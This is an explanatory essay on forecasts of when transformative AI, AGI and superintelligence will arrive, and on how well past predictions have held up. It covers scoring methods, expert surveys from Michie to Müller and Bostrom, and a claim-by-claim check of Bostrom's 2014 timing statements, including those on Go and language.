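# When researchers and AI company heads expect transformative AI, and how well earlier predictions have held up

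## What is being forecast, and how a forecast of a date can be graded

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on society. AI researchers give timelines in surveys, practised forecasters on prediction websites, and the heads of AI companies in interviews and essays. The dates run from the next few years to the next century and beyond, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they attach dates to different events and call them by similar names. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe artificial general intelligence, the best-known of these events, as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They add that people with similar training still reach very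 different dates from the same data.

### The events behind the dates

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought this left so much to judgement that he added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example in surveillance or weapons. A system could therefore qualify while lacking many human abilities. *Forecasting Transformative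 AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) instead set the threshold at AI that replaces people in half or more of economically useful work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level, though definitions vary, including among company heads. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an exact one. It reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters (people with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments) that the institute surveys repeatedly. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

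Two further terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although one would expect similar dates because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

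HLMI does not mean the same thing in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI, has the same "every task" wording as its successors. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a different survey held in 2019, uses HLMI for machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a system that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. These last two definitions are easier to meet than the ESPAI one. They are also easy to confuse with it, and Sarma and colleagues attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to ESPAI results at one point in their review.

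Superintelligence is the most demanding milestone. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared it with the best human brains and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which it would surpass them.

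The choice of definition can determine whether a forecast turns out to be early or late. One task in Grace and colleagues' survey is to install the wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and whatever information a human would get, with no further human help. Suppose that in 2032 AI systems outdo good professionals at all desk work, including an electrical contractor's estimates, load calculations and permit forms. In 2038 a robot can wire a house, but at six times an electrician's price. In 2045 the robot becomes cheaper than the electrician, and wiring was the last task in which people had an advantage. A forecast of 2038 would then be six years late for AGI as LEAP defines it, and seven years early for HLMI solely because of the cost condition. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses a similarly strict definition, under which robots able to do most human labour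 do not count if they cost too much to replace low-wage workers.

Transformative AI could fall almost anywhere in this history. It came before the other milestones if AI-run science had already set off an industrial revolution in 2030, and it may have come last if builders took twenty years to buy the robots. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when companies deploy it widely, and when society measurably changes. That means a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The length of the gaps between these moments is disputed. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

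### What a forecast commits its author to

The loosest kind of forecast is a single date, such as "AGI in 2030". The forecaster has not said how likely the date is or how near a miss still counts, so if AGI comes in 2033, admirers and critics will have no agreed way to decide whether the forecast was right.

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. If that year passes without the event, this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance. The median doesn't show how the forecaster's probability is spread across other years. Two people with a median of 2040 may give very different chances that the event happens by 2030, such as 5% and 35%.

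A full set of probabilities over years removes that gap, because it gives a chance for every year and should also give one for "never". In practice, nobody writes down a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, so the final curve depends partly on the analyst's choices. The form of the question also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI twice as far away as those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years.

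Conditions attached to a forecast are easily left out of headlines. LEAP's median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median would be some years later. The 40% is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

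The remaining form is the scenario, a narrative in which named developments follow one another month by month or year by year. It commits its author to a mechanism and an order of events, which gives a later reader far more to check than a date does. It is also unlikely to come true in full. A scenario of ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has about an 11% chance of doing so. It may still be useful. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. But unless a scenario's author attaches probabilities to the steps, a reader can check only which steps happened, not how well the author judged their chances.

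### Scoring a forecast when the answer is known

The usual grade for a probability is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Over many questions one takes the average. The square has a purpose: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to state the probability he or she actually believes. If the honest belief is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

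If an event happens after forecaster A gave it a 9% chance and forecaster B gave it 2%, A's score is (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83 and B's is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96. On this measure, both forecasters look about equally bad.

The likelihood ratio shows the difference between A and B more clearly. It is the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave, or 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5. A reader who had trusted both equally should now think A 4.5 times as likely as B to have the better picture of the world, or about 82% against 18%. When the probabilities are small, two Brier scores can be nearly equal even though the likelihood ratio is very large. If A had given 1% and B 0.001%, their scores would be 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but the ratio would be 1,000 to 1.

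The ratio only compares one forecast with another, so beating B does not make A a good forecaster. Someone who had given the event 60% would have beaten A by nearly 7 to 1, with a Brier score of 0.16.

A forecaster's median year is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened, so their Brier score for that year is 0.25 whether or not it has. A median can therefore be graded at its own date only by comparing its score with that of another forecast for the same year.

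### Why an event's failure to arrive says so little

Most forecasts of AGI or HLMI have not reached their median dates, and the fact that the event has not happened yet is only weak evidence for choosing between forecasts that both gave it a low probability by now. Suppose forecaster A gave a 10% chance that some event would happen by the end of 2022, and forecaster B gave 1%. If the event did not happen, A had given that outcome 90% and B had given it 99%, so the evidence favours B by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour B by about 52% to 48%. If the event had happened, the evidence would have favoured A by 10 to 1.

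The fact that an event has not happened yet is informative about a forecast only when the forecaster gave it a good deal of probability of happening by now. The table continues the invented case. Each row includes all the earlier years, so its ratio replaces the one above it, and the ratios should not be multiplied together.

| By the end of | A's probability | B's probability | If the event has not happened | If it has happened |
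|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 1% | 1.1 to 1 for B | 10 to 1 for A |
| 2030 | 30% | 5% | 1.4 to 1 for B | 6 to 1 for A |
| 2040 | 60% | 15% | 2.1 to 1 for B | 4 to 1 for A |
| 2050 | 80% | 25% | 3.8 to 1 for B | 3.2 to 1 for A |

The same is true of real forecasts. Researchers surveyed in the 2016 ESPAI gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that outcome favours even a sceptic who had called it impossible by only 1.1 to 1. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had a probability of "at least 10%" within twenty years. If 2036 passes without it, that will barely count against him, and even less because "at least 10%" is compatible with almost any higher number.

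Graders therefore turn to nearer questions with definite answers, such as benchmark scores or the 39 tasks in the 2023 ESPAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions settled since its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Such questions show who understood the direction and speed of progress, but it is less certain that they show who is right about AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts, warns that skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to radically new ones decades away.

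### Three traps in grading

Vague wording makes a forecast hard to grade. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) looked at four existing definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. For instance, it is unclear what would count as a radical change to welfare or power. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, acknowledged that most people who encountered his own organisation's definition misunderstood it. Exact wording creates a different problem, since the thing one can check may not be the thing one cares about. The forecasting website Metaculus defines AGI by four concrete conditions, which 80,000 Hours considers both too strict, because they include robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

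Another mistake is to pick out the correct predictions afterwards. A forecaster who makes forty predictions, each with one chance in five of coming true, should expect about eight to come true, and quoting only those eight would make the forecaster look skilled. Fixing the list of predictions in advance and grading all of them avoids this problem. ESPAI comes close to doing so. In 2022 and 2023 it repeated the questions about all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, with small edits to the wording, whether or not the researchers thought AI could already do the tasks.

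Another error is treating correlated predictions as independent. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed, language models scored well above expectations on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Suppose A had given each of three such results a 9% chance and B had given each 2%. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply, and A would lead by 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91 to 1. If the same improvement in language models produced all three, so that they could only occur together, they would count as one result and A would lead by 4.5 to 1. In real cases, the ratio lies somewhere between these two.

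The same caution applies to agreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates carries more weight because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. The methods don't seem fully independent, because the people behind all of them watched the same product launches and could read one another's numbers. 80,000 Hours says that ChatGPT's release caused many people to shorten their estimates.

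## Forecasts of human-level AI before 2014

The first forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI are nearly as old as the electronic computer. The best-known ones were made between 1950 and 1970, and people often cite them as proof that AI researchers always promise too much. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources and read them in context. Some are better examples of overconfidence than others.

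### The claims of 1950 to 1970

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A computer will fool an average questioner three times in ten, "in about fifty years' time" | about 2000 |
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | In twenty years' time machines will have the technical ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
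| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest problems of science: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | roughly the 1990s |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" will exist "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 |

None of these predictions came true on time. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when a computer beat the reigning world champion in a match. Turing's claim is much narrower than the others and falls well short of predicting that machines would do all human work. In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected the questioner to be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

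Simon, a founder of AI research, also said in 1960 that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. That reading may be too kind, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, so the remark doesn't withdraw Simon's claim about "any work". He did not say that machines would be cheaper at everything, which the ESPAI definition requires, but his forecast was wrong about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980.

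Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast of the period. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach 1970), a *Life* magazine article, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Other researchers thought this wishful, and many estimated fifteen years instead. Minsky denied the quotation and later said it was made up. Darrach was also careless elsewhere, calling Turing "Ronald" and imagining the robot Shakey roaming the moon for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981.

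These men were also unusual in giving dates. Most early AI researchers published nothing about how fast they expected the field to progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to write about it.

### Michie's poll of 1972

A poll published in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, gives some idea of what less outspoken researchers thought. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of a human adult. About 27% said twenty years or less, 32% chose fifty years and 42% said more than fifty.

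The median answer of fifty years pointed to 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was further ahead than the median in almost every survey since, and that nearly three quarters of the answers could still turn out to be right. The fifty-year date has since passed, so roughly three in five answers have now proved wrong. The poll was crude, with only five possible answers and none between twenty and fifty years, so a respondent who expected AI in 35 years had to choose one or the other. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field initially expected human-level AI within a couple of decades.

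After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the predictions from the literature.

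To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI, or the median date from a group. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged. Loose phrases such as "within a hundred years" required judgement, because they could mean a date near the end of the century or a range with its midpoint at fifty years.

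Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predictions often differed by fifty years, but that about a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster spoke. These were 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert and 13 of the other 33. A common explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant now, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for this. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

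Forecasters who keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years are not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Suppose someone thinks that AI needs one breakthrough, which has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year. The chance that it comes within twenty years is then about 50%. After ten years without it, the chance that it comes within the next twenty is still about 50%, so this forecaster could reasonably keep saying "twenty years" until it came.

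Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, and one of its categories was "expert authority". An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a piece with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

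Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts made their own version of the data, removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries and adding some predictions, for a total of 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This 18-year gap does not necessarily mean that either group is better informed, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

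Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had the same spread of time horizons as the full set, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection effect. If two people in 1980 had predicted AI in 20 and 60 years, only the first could have been wrong by 2012, so failed predictions are disproportionately short ones. If they still match the full set, later forecasters must have given shorter horizons than earlier ones, so the match is no evidence that the two groups thought alike. A direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 does show similar horizons, except that the six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years.

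The sample is narrow, and no reanalysis can fix that. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012, including one with Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder known for his forecast of 2028. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

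### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". He relied on hardware trends, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz had done before him. The method starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. The forecaster then takes the amount of computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, assumes that it will keep doubling at its past rate, and finds the year in which it matches the brain. If the brain performs B operations per second, the money now buys b, and b doubles every d years, the wait is

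d × log₂(B / b)

As an invented example, if the brain has a million times the computing power of a computer, and computing power doubles every 18 months, computers will catch up after about 20 doublings, or 30 years. If the estimate for the brain is a thousand times too low, the date moves back by only about ten doublings, or 15 years. The method is attractive mainly because it tolerates such errors, since nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision.

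The weak point is the step from hardware to intelligence, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program, and the formula doesn't include how long people will take to find it. Armstrong and Sotala accept extrapolation where progress comes from "grind", meaning steady work and money, but object that forecasters who go from computing trends to AI often fail to show that no new insight is needed. Kurzweil places computing within a broader law of accelerating evolution and technology, but Armstrong and Sotala consider his own expertise the main evidence for that law.

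The date he predicted has not arrived yet. Whether he turns out to be right will depend on the rules of the test, since a machine that passes Turing's five-minute version might fail if expert judges questioned it for several hours.

### Conference polls from 2006 to 2011

Polls of experts became more common after 2005, and the answers depended heavily on who was asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the workshop that founded the field. Of 123 people asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than fifty years and 41% said never.

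Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI. The respondents gave a 50% chance of AI passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The sample was tiny and the answers weren't anonymous. The first date already looks too late, because language models that solve competition mathematics problems can presumably pass a written third-grade exam. The other two dates are still well in the future. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a 2011 conference and got a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

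### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample, partly for use in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they questioned four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often sceptical of large claims
- AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI, most of them doing technical work
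- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They also estimated the chance that, within 2 years of HLMI and within 30, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The table gives the median answers.

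| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

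The AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies, strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The AGI group also raised the overall estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years to 75%, while the most-cited authors put it at 50%. The medians exclude everyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, but 28 did for the 90% year, and counting them as very late answers would push that median beyond 2075.

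The people who declined to answer may have been more sceptical still. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from two of the groups to reply. Three did, and their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to rule it out.

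All four of the 10% years have now passed. Drawing a straight line between each group's 10% and 50% years gives a 13% to 19% chance that HLMI would exist by 2026. If it does not exist, someone who had ruled it out entirely gave that outcome at most about 1.2 times the probability these groups did. If it does exist, the groups gave it 13 to 19 times the probability that someone who had put it at 1% did, but their median dates were at least 14 years too late.

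### Whether current systems meet the poll's definition

One could argue that HLMI in this sense already exists, because the standard is "a typical human". A typical person without training cannot draft a contract, diagnose a rash or write software, and current language models do all three. A list of professions also includes many specialised desk jobs, so AI systems might compete with people in most of the professions listed.

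Carrying out a profession means more than performing well on samples of its work. An accountant keeps a client's books in order for years, notices things nobody asked about and takes responsibility for mistakes. Companies still rely on people to assign work to AI systems and check the results. The word "most" in Müller and Bostrom's definition is also ambiguous. They later conceded that they should have said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. The second reading includes nurses, cooks, cleaners, drivers and builders, and robots cannot do most of those jobs. Müller and Bostrom thought that a high-level machine intelligence would very likely pass the Turing test, but a machine might pass by conversing well and still be unable to do most jobs.

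The objections seem stronger. "Typical human" most naturally means someone who does the job, because an untrained person would be trivial to match in any profession that takes years to learn. On that reading, AI systems in late 2026 do not meet the definition, although they come much closer in desk work than in the rest of the economy.

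## What Superintelligence said about timing in 2014, and what happened

The survey dates in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came from his poll with Müller, but he had been publishing his own views on timing since the 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his 1998 paper, set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century (by about 2033). By 2014 he was far more cautious, which the paper's record justified.

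### The 1998 paper

Like Kurzweil, Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when computers would match it. For a high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high estimate between 2015 and 2024.

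Bostrom was right both times. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as he recorded in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

The computers arrived on schedule, but Bostrom's expectations about software did much worse. He thought programmers could copy the brain's basic principles once neuroscientists had worked them out, and he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need fifteen years, until 2012. They still haven't done it. He also thought that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing each error back through its connections and adjusting them, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Much of the later progress came from this method, which developers have used to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections.

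Bostrom soon softened the forecast. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2003) outlined a case that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century. In a 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

### The book's claims about dates

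In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict its date. He had also stopped trying to use brain science to estimate when AI would arrive. He now argued that the brain is strong evidence that machine intelligence is possible, but that nobody can predict how fast neuroscientists will make the necessary discoveries. The preface and first two chapters still contain several claims about when things will happen or in what order.

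| Claim | How firmly Bostrom put it | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough in AI comes this century | "somewhat likely" | Open |
| Human-level AI arrives by mid-century | "a fairly sizeable chance" | Open |
| Human-level AI has still not arrived by 2075, or even 2100 | A 10% chance "seems too low" | Open |
| Technologies that will reshape the world within 15 years already exist as laboratory prototypes | "probably" | Partly right for language models |
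| Go programs beat the world champion in about a decade | "might", if progress kept its pace | Happened in about half the time |
| Adult-level language understanding comes with general intelligence, or just before it | "in all likelihood" | Probably wrong |
| AI is the first route to superintelligence | "might plausibly" | On course |
| Nobody emulates a human brain within about 15 years | More confident than about AI | Almost certain to hold |
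| Parents can select embryos for many more traits within 10 to 20 years | No hedge | Happened, with weak predictions |
| Genetic enhancement has no significant effect on society before mid-century | Such an effect is "unlikely" | On course |
| Healthy people do not widely use brain implants any time soon | Wide use "seems unlikely" | Correct so far |
| Computers cannot replay the evolution of intelligence by brute force, even after a century of progress | No hedge | Correct so far |

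### Human-level AI by mid-century

Bostrom wrote that human-level AI, as the poll defined it, had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a "non-trivial" chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He gave no numbers, and arrival in 2030, 2050 or 2120 would fit what he wrote equally well. He called this a weak conclusion and used it to argue that the subject deserved a closer look, which required much less precision than a forecast.

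Bostrom thought the poll's 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075 was too high. In his view, the chance that it would not arrive even by 2100 was more than 10%. He also quoted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose forecast he considered typical of experts: a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. By Bostrom's standard, Nilsson's figure for 2100 was overconfident too.

This correction was reasonable in 2014, especially as the poll's medians excluded everyone who had answered "never". Progress since then has made a very late arrival look less likely. The correction is compatible with an early arrival, because Bostrom did not say which years should lose the probability he wanted to move past 2100. Taking it all from the 2060s, for example, would leave the chance of human-level AI by 2030 unchanged.

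Bostrom also offered the rule of thumb that a technology which will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. Language models don't fit this rule neatly. By 2014 researchers had neural networks that could translate sentences, but these were only distant ancestors of ChatGPT. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

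### Go

In 2012 the Go program Zen reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, at this rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade, or around 2022.

AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *Book Review* (2026), a reader's assessment of Bostrom's book, lists the Go prediction among those that were "spot on". That is generous, because although Bostrom was right that the champion would lose fairly soon, it took only about half as long as he suggested.

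Part of the problem is that dan ranks are not evenly spaced in skill. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), amateur ranks rise to 7 dan and professional ranks to at least 9 dan, and the top ranks seem closer together than the lower ones. Counting every rank from 6 dan amateur to 9 dan professional gives ten steps, which may be where the estimate of a decade came from. If the upper steps are smaller, Zen was less than ten years of steady progress away from the champion.

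Progress was uneven, however. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. That was a gain of one rank in about four years, although ratings from fast and slow games may not be comparable. Zen seems to have been falling behind the trend when AlphaGo overtook it.

The earlier gains had come from Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by simulating many games that continue from it and counting how often they end in a win. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* dates an important version of the method to 2006 and notes that it let programmers use extra processors to make their programs play better. Late in 2014, programmers began to consider deep neural networks. AlphaGo used one network to propose promising moves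 and another to estimate who was winning, so the search spent less time on bad moves. The networks alone played about as well as the best tree-search programs, and AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs when it combined them with search.

DeepMind also had far more computing power than earlier developers. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, and the Future of Life Institute considers hardware critical to AlphaGo's improvement. Bostrom's trend line came from programs that used an older method and mostly had much smaller budgets, so he could not have used it to predict how strong a program would be once both changed.

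### Language

Many researchers thought that human-level language understanding was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. Bostrom wrote that if they were right, anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably already have an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be "a very short step" from having one.

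OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was an early test of this claim. It could summarise and translate documents, explain jokes and pass many written professional exams. It was much worse at ordinary tasks with several steps. That year, researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere published a test called GAIA, with questions that require looking things up, reading files and combining the results. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. GPT-4 also stated falsehoods with confidence and, unlike a new employee, did not retain what it learned from its conversations.

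The gap is much narrower in late 2026. AI systems can complete programming and research tasks that take skilled people hours, though they still cannot take over most jobs from start to finish.

Whether Bostrom was wrong depends on what counts as understanding language. If reading and writing like an educated adult is enough, language models came close in 2023, and the step he called very short has already taken more than three years. If understanding also requires the common sense to act on what one has read, GPT-4 did not have it, and the claim remains untested. But this stricter standard makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any failure at another task can be taken as proof that the system never really understood language.

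The looser standard seems fairer, because Bostrom distinguished understanding language from everything else. By that standard he was probably wrong that the abilities would arrive almost together, though he was right that they were closely connected, since developers built today's programming and research agents out of language models. A few pages earlier, he described how people once assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster, until a special-purpose program did it. Something similar, though less extreme, seems to have happened with language.

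### Brain emulation and biological enhancement

Bostrom thought AI might plausibly lead to superintelligence first. He gave whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer) "some chance" of being faster. He expected biological enhancement to be slower and to produce only relatively weak superintelligence. This ranking looks right so far. Bostrom thought AI would probably come first even if emulation advanced quickly, because programmers could borrow from partial emulations before anyone completed a full one. Emulation has not advanced quickly enough to test that argument.

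Bostrom was more confident that nobody would emulate a human brain before about 2029. In a 2008 technical roadmap, he and Anders Sandberg suggested that the necessary technology might exist around mid-century, with a wide margin of uncertainty. He expected researchers to start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and move on to the honeybee, the mouse, the monkey and finally the human. Researchers had mapped the worm's connections by the mid-1980s, but in 2014 they still did not know how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron.

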